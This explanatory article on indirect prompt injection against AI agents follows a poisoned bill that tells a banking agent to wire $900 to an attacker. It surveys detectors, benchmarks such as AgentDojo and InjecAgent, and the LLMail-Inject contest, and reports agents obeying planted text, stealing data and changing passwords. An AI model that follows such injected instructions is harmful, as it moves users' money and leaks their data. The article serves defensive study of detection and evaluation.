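# Detecting attacks on AI agents versus preventing the harm

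## What is an attack on an agent, and at which points can it be noticed or stopped?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent can also send an email, delete a file or make a payment, because software around the model turns parts of its output into real operations. As it works, the agent reads messages, web pages and documents, many of them written by people its user has never met. Some of this content contains text planted to make the agent do something its user did not ask for, an attack usually called indirect prompt injection.

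When such text arrives, a person or a program may recognise it as an attack. This is only loosely connected to whether the agent does the damage the attacker wanted. For example, the agent can still transfer money out of an account when the attack has been detected, and an attack can fail even if nobody notices it.

### How an agent pays a bill

An agent works in a loop. At each step, the model receives a context containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and every earlier tool call with its result. A reasoning model first writes some reasoning. The model then either replies to the user or writes a tool call, which is a short structured line that names a tool and its arguments. Software outside the model runs the call and adds the text it returns, called the tool output, to the context for the next step.

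*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated applications, includes a banking agent whose user asks it to pay the bill in a text file, and an attacker who wants it to send as much money as possible elsewhere. Suppose the bill is for $100, and the attacker has added a few lines to the file telling the agent to send $900 to a different account. Normally the agent would read the file, send $100 to the payee and tell the user. It still reads the file first, but this puts the attacker's lines in the model's context, and what happens next depends on how the model handles them.

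### Why instructions and data look alike to a model

Early work on manipulating language models assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form, in which a stranger with no access to an application reaches its model by leaving words on a web page or sending an email that the application retrieves. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing chat and on code-completion tools, and compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code. The consequences they listed included data theft, fraud, self-spreading messages, and summaries that mislead the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attack as one carried out by a third party, neither the user nor the AI.

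Older software had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the values so that a value can never run as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token (word fragment) in a sequence. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges.

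Developers use special tags to mark which parts of the context are the user's message and which are tool output. The model is supposed to obey the user and only consult the tool output. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model keeps these distinctions internally. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical neutral text in different tags, so that a probe could learn only the effect of the tag. In their case study, text in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning, both under its correct tags and with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, so style outweighed the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attack success rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

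Even a perfectly marked boundary would not settle whether the agent should act on a request in a document, because that depends on what the user asked for. The bill is itself a request to pay money into a given account, and the user wants the agent to act on it. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case. A line in a document that asks for a report to be sent to some address is mere content if the user wants a summary, but the same line is a legitimate command if the user has told the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

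In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) turn this into an informal impossibility argument. An attacker can always make a false claim that would justify the action if true, such as that the supplier has changed banks, and a rule that rejects all such claims will also reject the true ones. How much this matters in practice depends on whether the system can check the claim elsewhere, for instance against a list of known payees.

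### Flag, block, side effect, harm

A detector raises a flag when it classifies something as an attack. The detector may be a trained classifier, a probe or a second language model, and it may examine text, activations or the agent's activity. A flag alone does not stop an attack. A block is a step that keeps flagged text or a proposed action from taking effect. For example, the system may delete the text, abort the run, or hold the action until the user confirms it. Software often combines flagging and blocking. One detector that Debenedetti and colleagues tested reads every tool output and aborts the agent as soon as it finds an injection. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) describes a system that separates them, in which a fast first filter passes suspicious text to a slower second check without blocking anything.

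A side effect is a change the agent makes outside its own text, such as sending an email, deleting a file or making a payment. Some side effects are wanted, like the $100 payment. Harm is the loss an attack causes to a person, in money, private data or anything else of value. It usually comes from an unwanted side effect, but either can occur without the other. If the bank recalls the $900 before the user misses it, the side effect causes no lasting harm. A planted line that makes the agent misreport the due date can cost the user a late fee, even though the agent changed nothing outside its own text.

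### From planted text to a missing $900

The attack starts before the agent runs, when a dishonest supplier, or an intruder in the supplier's mailbox, adds the lines to the bill. At this stage, the agent's operator can notice them only if the file passes through a system the operator controls, such as a mail gateway with a scanner. Removing the lines there would stop the attack at the earliest possible point. The operator has no such gateway for text on the open web.

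Next the agent opens the file and the lines enter its context. A detector can now examine the words of the tool output and the activations they produce, and a block can still drop the lines or end the run before any money moves. The difficulty is recognising the attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of emails that differ in a single clause, with one version claiming an authorisation the user never gave. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard classifier could barely tell the paired emails apart. The test is hard by design, since neither email contains the stock phrases such classifiers learn to spot. Even a correct flag at this point doesn't show that the agent obeys the injected text. Kale and Vishwanath note that their own labels record only whether the agent has read it.

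At the next link, the agent either adopts the attacker's goal or does not, with no outward event. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, located this link by replaying AgentDojo runs up to the step where the agent reads the planted text, then letting each run finish several times. If reading the text settles the outcome, all the continuations from one point should end the same way. With reasoning off, this was nearly true of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On the banking tasks, differences between starting points accounted for 91% of the variance in outcomes. With reasoning on, the share fell to 66%, and more of the outcome was decided while the model was writing. The first 30% of its reasoning fixed about a third of what reading had left open. The shares vary a lot between models, so these figures do not transfer to other agents.

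A monitor can read this reasoning. Jia and colleagues suggest that a block could interrupt it or restate the user's request, but they did not test this. They also warn that noticing an injection is different from deciding whether to follow it. Among the banking cases that could go either way, most of the runs that complied discussed the injection early, but so did nearly half of those that resisted. In one run, the first half of the reasoning mentioned neither a password nor the planted text, and the agent then changed the account password as the attacker wanted. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the label "recognition but no reaction" for the reverse failure, where the reasoning identifies the risk but no successful defence follows.

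Activations show the same gap. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), a probe perfectly separated poisoned from clean tool outputs, with an AUROC of 1.00 (a ranking score where 0.5 is chance). Predicting whether the model would comply was much harder, with an AUROC of 0.72 on one benchmark and 0.54 on AgentDojo, though the AgentDojo figure rests on only 24 cases. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence because it reports interventions on the model. The difference between instruction and data could be read from Qwen-2.5-7B's activations with an AUROC of 0.92. Swapping that component between two prompts never changed the model's choice of tool in layers 8 to 16, but changed it in 82 to 98% of cases in layers 18 to 22. A probe may therefore read a signal at a layer where that signal does not determine the model's next action.

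The attacker's goal becomes visible when the model proposes a tool call, such as a transfer of $900 to an account the user never mentioned. A checker can compare the call with the user's request and the payee on the bill. In tests by Jia and colleagues, strong models distinguished planted calls from requested ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00. However, this check is the only step left before the call is executed. There may also be no steps between reading the injection and acting on it. With reasoning off, in 29% of the banking runs in which Qwen3-8B complied, it acted in the same step in which it read the injection.

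Even so, this is the last link at which a block on the agent's side can prevent the side effect altogether, and such a block does not need a flag. A rule that the user must confirm any payment to a new account holds back the $900 whether or not anyone has recognised an attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says an attack needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. One of the company's safeguards applies at the sink, when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. The system either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission.

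Some products try to stop attacks both when data comes in and before the agent acts. The Decoder reported in 2026 that Anthropic's Auto Mode scans incoming data for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions before they run. Attacks against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without these layers and 0% with them, but this comparison doesn't show which layer stopped the attacks.

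Once the bank's software executes the call, the agent's operator has mostly logs to look at, and only a delay at the bank could still stop the money. David C recommends logging tool calls, including failed ones, because attackers will probably need several tries to hone an attack. The side effect follows when the balance drops by $900. A program can detect this without reading any text by comparing the account before and after the run (a state check), but by then the damage can only be repaired. The consequence for the user comes last, perhaps days later, when they open a bank statement. Its size depends on whether the bank refunds the money.

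Real attacks can run longer than this one. The published incidents traced in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) had two or three stages in 2023 and as many as five later. Some left an implant that survived into later sessions, so blocking one transfer does not end such an attack.

### Flagged or not, harmed or not

For an attacked run, flag and harm combine in four ways.

| | The user loses $900 | The user loses nothing to the attacker |
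|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | The detector marks the bill as an attack and writes a log entry. Nobody has connected the log to a block, and the transfer goes through. | The detector marks the bill and the system aborts the run. The $900 stays in the account, and the $100 bill stays unpaid. |
| **No flag** | The detector passes the bill, and the agent sends the money. | The detector passes the bill, but the agent pays the $100 and ignores the extra lines. |

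The bottom-right case can be very common. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave two models 4,300 emails containing human-written injections, and told them to summarise the emails and report suspicious content. Neither model sent any emails on an attacker's behalf, but they differed in how many injections they reported. One reported 89.8%. The other, a version of the same model with extra training against injection, reported 54.6%, so roughly 1,950 attacks went unreported and did no harm.

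Detectors may also miss mostly weak attacks. When Kale and Vishwanath tested their probe on applications outside its training data, the agent ignored most of the attacks that the probe missed.

The top-right cell includes both runs in which a block prevented harm and runs in which the agent would have ignored the planted lines anyway. Counting the runs in which harm was prevented requires a comparison with the same agent undefended.

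### The basic measures

Three of the usual measures describe a detector, and three describe what the agent did. The examples use invented numbers.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (detection rate) | Share of attacks the detector flags | It flags 180 of 200 poisoned bills: 90% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless items the detector flags | It flags 20 of 1,000 clean bills: 2% |
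| AUROC | Chance that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless item, with ties counting half | The poisoned bill scores higher in 95 of 100 random pairs: 0.95 |
| Attack success rate | Share of attacked runs that meet the attacker's goal, by the benchmark's own check | The $900 leaves the account in 12 of 100 attacked runs: 12% |
| Benign utility | Share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack | It pays 80 of 100 clean bills correctly: 80% |
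| Utility under attack | Share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task | It pays 65 of 100 poisoned bills correctly: 65% |

Most detectors output a score and flag anything that scores above a threshold the operator picks. Raising the threshold cuts false alarms but also catches fewer attacks. AUROC, the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, covers all thresholds at once. It measures how well the detector ranks attacks above harmless items, not how many attacks get through at the threshold in use. On the paired emails, the two Prompt Guard versions had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59. A value below 0.5 means the harmless email in a random pair got the higher score more often than not.

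Benchmarks define utility under attack differently. Debenedetti and colleagues count a run as a success only if the agent completes the user's task without causing any adversarial side effect, so an agent that pays the $100 but also sends the $900 fails. Without that condition, the same run would count as a success. By their definitions, GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, had a benign utility of 69%, a utility under attack of 50% and an attack success rate of 48%. Command R+, a weaker model, had an attack success rate of 1%, but it completed only a quarter of its tasks without an attack.

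## How much harm does a given detection rate remove?

The true-positive rate counts every attack equally. Some planted texts would almost never fool the agent, while others would fool it half the time and do the user far more harm. The harm a detector removes therefore depends on which attacks it flags as well as how many.

### Expected harm, one attack at a time

In the poisoned bill example, we assume for now that every flag leads to a block. The user then loses the $900 only if the bill passes the detector, the agent complies and the bank completes the transfer. If the bill has a 20% chance of passing, the agent complies with half of the bills that pass, and the bank completes 90% of the resulting transfers, the chance of a loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 9%, and the expected loss is $81. We can multiply these figures because each is the chance of one step given that the earlier steps have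 happened.

For a whole population of attacks, one repeats this for each attack and adds up the results:

H = Σ mᵢ × cᵢ × aᵢ × Dᵢ

For attack i, mᵢ is the chance that the detector misses it, cᵢ the chance that the agent then complies, aᵢ the chance that the action completes, and Dᵢ the damage. Without a detector every mᵢ equals 1, and attack i does an expected harm of hᵢ = cᵢ × aᵢ × Dᵢ. The share of harm that the detector removes is then

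R = Σ (1 − mᵢ) × hᵢ / Σ hᵢ

R is also a detection rate, but it weights each attack by the harm it would have done. If all successful attacks do equal damage, R is the share of would-be successful attacks that the detector flags. Kale and Vishwanath measured this share for their probe and found a median of 95% across six models in applications the probe had been trained on.

The formula for R holds only if the detector doesn't change how the agent behaves on missed attacks and every flag leads to a block. If only 70% of flags lead to a block, and that share is the same for every attack, the detector removes only 70% of R.

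### Two detectors and 1,000 attacks

Suppose there are 1,000 attacks that would each do the same damage if they succeeded. Of these, 900 are crude and succeed 1% of the time against an undefended agent. The other 100 are well made and succeed 50% of the time.

| | 900 crude attacks | 100 well-made attacks | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes with no detector | 9 | 50 | 59 |
| Share that detector A flags | 99% | 10% | 90% |
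| Successes despite A | 0.1 | 45 | 45 |
| Share that detector B flags | 50% | 80% | 53% |
| Successes despite B | 4.5 | 10 | 14.5 |

Detector A catches a much larger share of attacks than detector B, but it reduces harm by only 24%, compared with 75% for B. Nearly all the attacks A catches are crude, and the 891 crude attacks it flags would have produced about nine successes. B misses half of the crude attacks, which allows 4.5 successes, but it prevents 40 of the 50 successes that the well-made attacks would have had.

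The gap can widen when some attacks do more damage than others. If a successful crude attack loses the victim $100 and a successful well-made one loses them $1,000, A removes 12% of the losses and B removes 79%.

The detection rate also changes when the mix of attacks changes. Suppose the crude attackers give up or improve, so that all 1,000 attacks are well made. A's detection rate drops from 90% to 10%, although the detector is unchanged, and 450 attacks succeed. B's detection rate rises from 53% to 80%, but 100 attacks succeed, more than succeeded against the undefended agent before the shift.

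### Why the averages cannot be multiplied

Of every 1,000 attacks, 45 get past A and succeed, and 14.5 get past B and succeed. An operator who knows only the averages might multiply A's 9.9% miss rate by the 5.9% attack success rate and estimate about 0.6%, or 6 per 1,000. The same calculation for B gives 28 per 1,000.

The error is a covariance, which Littlewood and Strigini (2004) describe in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* for two intrusion detectors watching the same computer network. The rate at which both miss an attack is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance, which is positive when the attacks that one detector tends to miss are also the ones the other tends to miss. The same formula applies if the second detector's chance of failing is replaced by the agent's chance of complying and completing the action. For detector A, the covariance is 3.9 percentage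 points, which accounts for 39 of the 45 successes. It is negative for detector B, at −1.3 points, because the attacks B misses are weaker than average.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack. If either of the two chances is roughly constant within a type, their covariance there is close to zero and multiplication is safe. In the table above, every crude attack has the same 1% chance of success, so it is enough to know how many of them each detector flags. Real attacks are harder to sort into types, and multiplying within a type that is defined too broadly will produce the same error.

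Stacked checks have this problem too. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested several checks on 560 proposed agent actions that should have been blocked. Two of the checks were judges, language models that read an action and return a verdict, and each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% on its own, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

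Yang also added a pack of rules for cloud services, which reduced the rule layer's own misses by a fifth. But a stack of three judges had already caught every dangerous action the pack newly caught, so, as with detector A, the improvement was in cases that were not going to cause harm. Nobody in this experiment adapted attacks to the checks, so the rules and judges may not remain nearly independent against an attacker who knows the rules.

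Part of the correlation may arise because some cases are hard for every judge. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied defences against users who try to extract harmful answers from a chatbot. Among pairs of safeguards that did not include a guard model, how hard each harmful behaviour was to elicit accounted for 71% of the association. Yang could not determine how much of the judges' overlap has this cause, as estimates ranged from 32% to 62% depending on the method.

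### Guardrails on household robots

In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured detection and harm on the same runs. Their agents are simulated household robots that take instructions in words and plan their movements with a language model. The attacks are jailbreaks, in which the user disguises a dangerous instruction, such as one that would start a fire. This threat differs from planted text, but the question of how detection relates to harm is the same.

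The researchers attached six guardrails to the same robot, one at a time, and recorded two rates. The bypass rate is the share of unsafe runs in which the guardrail never intervenes. The hazard success rate is the share of unsafe runs in which the dangerous outcome occurs in the simulator. A program checks for that outcome by comparing the final state of the objects with the task's annotated end state. For tasks without an annotated end state, GPT-4o judges the robot's actions.

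With GPT-4o as the planner and no guardrail, 48% of the attacks ended in the hazard. The last column below is calculated by comparing each hazard rate with that figure.

| Guardrail | Bypass rate | Hazard success rate | Share of hazards removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | 82% | 24% | 50% |
| AgentSpec | 80% | 36% | 26% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, reading the plan as text | 44% | 21% | 56% |
| MADRA | 22% | 13% | 72% |
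| RoboSafe | 7% | 6% | 88% |

Llama Guard intervened in 56% of the attacks and removed 56% of the hazards, so the attacks it missed were, on average, about as dangerous as the ones it caught. Multiplying averages would have correctly estimated the harm this guardrail removed. MADRA and RoboSafe removed a somewhat smaller share of the hazards than their intervention rates of 78% and 93%, which suggests the attacks they missed were a little more dangerous than average.

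RoboGuard and AgentSpec have almost the same bypass rate, but RoboGuard removed twice as much of the harm. RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of runs, yet the hazard rate fell by 24 percentage points, from 48% to 24%, so better-chosen interventions cannot explain all of the difference. With another planner, DeepSeek-V3.2, RoboGuard intervened in just 7% of runs while the hazard rate fell from 42% to 24%. Wang and colleagues credit RoboGuard's replanning step, which returns a rejected plan to the robot's planner and asks for a safer one. Runs in which the revised plan went ahead probably count as bypassed. If so, the bypass rate leaves out the benefit of these revisions, which appears only in the hazard rate.

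RoboSafe's figures were strong, but it also stopped 91% of safe instructions. The robot completed 11% of its safe tasks with RoboSafe, compared with 65% with no guardrail.

### The LLMail-Inject contest

The largest stage-by-stage record for planted text comes from a public contest that ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025). Entrants wrote emails meant to make a simulated assistant send specific information to a specific address, and could revise and resubmit emails that failed. The system logged whether the assistant retrieved the email, whether the email escaped detection by the defence, whether the assistant called the email-sending tool, and whether the destination and content were what the attacker wanted. An attack fully succeeded only if it met all of these conditions.

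*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) tabulates the stages for both phases of the contest.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 370,724 | 90,916 |
| Assistant retrieved the email | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| Email escaped detection | 50.6% | 48.5% |
| Assistant called the tool | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Full success | 0.8% | 0.3% |

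About half of the emails went undetected, but fewer than one in a hundred succeeded. Most of the undetected emails failed because the assistant never called the tool.

The tool-call row includes calls that followed a flagged email, because the log recorded those too, so R can be estimated directly. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), the paper that describes the data, gives counts for emails that the assistant retrieved. Of about 183,000 that a defence detected, 21,400 led to a fully correct tool call, with the right destination and content. Of about 180,000 undetected emails, only 3,000 did.

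The defences therefore flagged half of all these emails but 88% of the ones that worked on the assistant. Multiplying the averages would give about 12,000 successful attacks, four times the actual number. This is the same pattern as detector B's, on a much larger scale. One plausible reason is that blunt, explicit commands are easy both for a model to follow and for a detector to recognise.

The 88% is still a rough figure. Some levels of the contest used spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text for the model but flags nothing, so every email on those levels counts as undetected. If spotlighting made the assistant less likely to comply, the undetected emails would look safer for reasons unrelated to any detector. The contestants' methods may also affect the figure. An entrant who gets the tool call right before trying to evade the detector will send many emails that are both effective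 and flagged. Ordinary attackers don't get feedback on each stage, so their mix of emails might be different.

The attacks that matter are those that would succeed, and Hashmi and colleagues tried to predict full success from the emails. They scored the predictions by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of fully successful attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct. On a random split of the data, the F1 was 0.17. When they trained on the first phase and tested on the second, it was zero, and even the best possible threshold would have raised it only to 0.02. At least for this simple text classifier, an email's wording was a poor predictor of whether the attack would work, so measuring R seems to require running the agent on the attacks.

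They found later stages easier to predict, with an F1 of 0.94 for whether a tool call would go to the right destination. They suggest treating early detection of intent and late checking of tool arguments as separate jobs. But that score overstates how predictable the late stage is, because most of the calls had the right destination. By AUROC, which does not depend on how common the positives are, predicting the destination (0.63) was harder than predicting whether an undetected email would trigger a call (0.70).

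### Attackers who try again

So far we have assumed that each attack is tried only once. If every attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, that chance is about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred, which is why some AI laboratories publish success rates for many attempts as well as for one.

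A well-made attack gets past detector B and succeeds 10% of the time, so an attacker who sends ten has a 65% chance of at least one success. Against detector A, at least one of the ten is almost certain to succeed.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An average success rate of 1% could mean that one agent in a hundred always complies and the other ninety-nine never do, in which case repeating the attack on the same agent doesn't help. But an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts.

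Flags can help against repeated attempts even when the detection rate is poor, if somebody acts on them. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed, 5% raise a flag, and the rest fail unnoticed. An attacker with unlimited attempts will eventually succeed, but if the operator blocks the attacker at the first flag, the chance of succeeding before then is only one in six. This depends on linking the attempts to one attacker, which is hard when new email addresses are free.

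### False alarms over a whole task

A false-positive rate that looks small for one tool output adds up over a task. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs and each flag aborts the run, a task that reads 15 harmless outputs finishes without a flag only 46% of the time (0.95^15). The detector aborts the other 54% of runs even though no attacker is present.

That calculation treats false alarms as independent. If they were all concentrated in the same few tasks, the detector would stop only 5% of tasks, and if each fell in a different task, it would stop 75%. If the alarms are independent, an operator willing to lose 5% of tasks needs a false-positive rate of about 0.34% per output.

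The false alarm rate depends on which harmless text the agent reads, much as the detection rate depends on the mix of attacks. Hashmi and colleagues tested a detector on NotInject, a set of 339 harmless texts containing words that often appear in attacks, and it flagged 65% of them. After they added similar examples to the training data, it flagged 0.6%.

Attacks are also rare compared with ordinary text. If 100 of a million tool outputs contain attacks, a detector with a true-positive rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 99 of the attacks and 9,999 harmless outputs. About 99% of its flags are therefore false, and catching the last attack would hardly change that percentage.

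Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same point about computer networks. He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. He thought a security officer who got too many false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm.

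Mostly false flags are tolerable if they only trigger an automated second check, because a program's accuracy does not drop after many false alarms. In the example above, the first detector flags about 10,000 of the million outputs. If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, it would leave roughly 200 flags, about half of them genuine. Two language-model judges are a poor choice for this because Yang's judges often missed the same actions.

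## How do benchmarks establish what an attacked agent did?

An attack success rate depends on what the benchmark counts as a success. For the poisoned bill, one benchmark might count a reply that tells the user to pay the attacker. Another might require a tool call that would send the $900, and a third might require that the $900 has left a simulated account. An agent that behaved the same way every time could still get a different score on each.

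Benchmarks for planted text have used four main kinds of evidence: the model's reply, a tool call made on prepared input, a run in which another model simulates the tools, and the final state of a working environment. The later kinds tend to reveal more about side effects.

### The model's reply

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the BIPIA benchmark. Each test prompt combines a user's request with an email, a web page, a table, a news article or some code that contains a planted instruction. The models had no tools, and scoring uses only the reply to determine whether the model followed the planted instruction. The scoring methods are fixed rules, a program that identifies the reply's language, and a language model as judge. Across 86,250 test prompts, GPT-4 followed the planted instruction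 31% of the time, and the average for 25 models was 12%.

Some attacks do harm through the reply itself. In one example, GPT-4 recommends a fake antivirus program because a web page contained instructions to do so, and a user who trusts the answer may install it. BIPIA also includes attacks that make the model put malicious code in its answer, but that code does nothing until somebody runs it, which BIPIA doesn't test. A model without tools also can't send an email or move money, so we can learn little about side effects from a BIPIA score.

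Studies that judge attacks from text can also define success differently, so two success rates on BIPIA may measure different things. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) reports attack success on BIPIA too, but it used GPT-3.5-Turbo to judge whether the injected instructions made the reply deviate from the intended one. A reply can deviate because the planted text confused the model, even if the attacker gained nothing.

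### A single tool call

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests models that have tools, but the tools never run. Each case starts as if the agent had already called the right tool, and the test program gives the agent a prepared output containing the attacker's instruction. In one case, the user asks for reviews of a dentist, and a review contains an instruction to book an appointment. The attack counts as a success if the agent's next action is to call the booking tool. Combining 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions gives 1,054 cases. Attacks on GPT-4 succeeded in 24% of the cases where its output was usable.

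A tool call is stronger evidence of a side effect than a reply, because a deployed agent's software would execute the call unless something blocked it. But the agent might never have opened the poisoned review on its own, and a real booking service might have rejected the call. Because the case ends at the call, it also doesn't show whether the agent would then have finished the user's task.

An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's resistance. About 30% of the attacker instructions that GPT-4 generated for InjecAgent lacked details the tool needed, such as the currency for a sale of Bitcoin. Even an agent that followed such an instruction would have had to ask for them, and the benchmark would have counted that as a failed attack. Zhan and colleagues added the missing details by hand.

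Stealing data takes two calls, one to fetch the data and one to send it to the attacker. If an agent makes the first call, the test uses GPT-4 to generate the returned data and continues for another step. Claude 2 fetched the data in 26.5% of the data-theft cases and completed the theft in 14.8%, so it abandoned or failed nearly half of the thefts it started. GPT-4, tested as an agent, fetched the data in 32.7% of cases and completed the theft in 31.9%.

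WASP, a 2025 benchmark for web-browsing agents by Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, also separately measures how often agents start pursuing the attacker's goal and how often they complete it. The completion rate is the closer measure of harm. However, an agent may stop halfway because it recognised the attack or because it got lost on a website, and a more capable successor would get lost less often. A low completion rate is therefore a poor reason to expect the next model to be safe when the starting rate is high.

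Agent Security Bench (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers attacks from both users and the environment in ten domains, with about three tools per task. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) groups it with InjecAgent as a test of isolated steps and counts one step per task. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts about three steps per task but classes it as a benchmark whose environments keep no state. In such a benchmark, a transfer at one step does not lower the balance at the next.

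### A run that a model simulates and judges

A benchmark that follows an agent through a whole task needs something to answer the agent's tool calls. ToolEmu (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model. When the agent calls a banking tool, the model writes a response that a bank might plausibly return, so nobody has to program a mock bank. A language model also scores the finished run. ToolEmu was designed to test how agents handle requests that leave out important details. Zhan and colleagues based InjecAgent on 330 tools from ToolEmu.

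A simulated run can reveal a plan that unfolds over many steps, which a single tool call cannot. But the simulator generates details such as an account balance, which may not reflect a transfer the agent made ten steps earlier. Mou and colleagues add that the simulator's randomness makes results hard to reproduce.

Debenedetti and colleagues raise a further objection specific to planted text. The simulator and the judge are language models too, and they may read the same attacker's instructions as the agent. An injection that fools the agent may also fool the judge into recording a successful attack as a failure. The most persuasive attacks would cause the most such errors, so measured success could fall as attacks improved. Debenedetti and colleagues raised this as a possibility and did not measure how often it happens. A judge that saw only the executed tool calls would be less exposed,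 though a call's arguments can also contain the attacker's words.

### AgentDojo and the final state

AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, implements its applications as ordinary code. Each of its four environments has a mutable state, meaning data that can change during the run. The workspace environment, for example, has an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. Its tools are functions that read or write this data, so an event the agent adds to the calendar is still there when it next looks. The state starts with harmless dummy data, and some fields are marked as places where an attacker could plant text.

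A user task consists of a request in plain language, a utility function, and a list of the tool calls needed to complete the request. The utility function receives the agent's output and the state before and after the run, and returns true if the agent did what the user asked. An injection task pairs an attacker's goal with a security function, which checks in the same way whether the attack achieved that goal. Both functions are fixed code, so planted text cannot change how they evaluate the run. The list of tool calls shows which content the agent will have to read, and the benchmark plants the attack in that content.

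Every user task is then combined with every injection task in the same environment.

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The 629 cases reuse 97 requests and 27 goals, so they are not independent. The published margin of error, about four percentage points for GPT-4o, is calculated as if they were, so it is probably too narrow. Success rates also vary widely around the overall average. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack environment, where the attacker controls much of what the agent reads, while attacks pursuing one of the travel goals never succeeded.

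### One case, from planted text to verdict

The poisoned bill corresponds to one of the 144 banking cases. Here is how that case would go with the $100 and $900 from the running example.

1. The test program sets up a fresh banking environment, writes the planted text into the bill and keeps a copy of the state.
2. The agent receives the user's request and calls the tool that reads files. The tool returns the bill, including the planted text.
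3. The agent makes one or more transfers, or none. Each transfer changes the simulated account.
4. When the agent stops, the test program passes its output and both versions of the state to the two functions. The utility function looks for the $100 payment to the supplier, and the security function looks for money sent to the attacker.

There are four possible verdicts:

| Transfers during the run | User's task done | Attacker's goal met | Where the run counts as a success |
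|---|---|---|---|
| $100 to the supplier | Yes | No | Utility under attack |
| $100 to the supplier, $900 to the attacker | Yes | Yes | Attack success rate |
| $900 to the attacker | No | Yes | Attack success rate |
| None | No | No | Neither |

The third measure, benign utility, comes from running the same request without the planted text.

This scoring does not use the detector's verdict. If a detector aborts a run before any payment, the run goes in the fourth row, along with runs in which the agent got stuck. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes report the share of runs outside the first row as an untargeted attack success rate, since any of them would satisfy an attacker who only wants to disrupt the user's work.

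A state check shows that the simulated account changed, but not whether a real bank would have held the transfer for review. It tests only the goal its author specified, and it may contain errors. The travel goal that never succeeded required the agent both to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of the two, and AgentDojo counted each of those runs as a failed attack, even though an unwanted hotel booking would probably still harm the user.

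### Less predictable tasks

Li and colleagues point out that an agent given the bill task can tell from the request alone that it will need to read a file and then send money. They found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads. Few of the benchmark's documents contain instructions that the agent should follow. A defence can therefore score well by fixing the plan at the start or ignoring every instruction in a tool output. In practice, such a defence would break ordinary work, for example when a checkout page contains an instruction to log in first.

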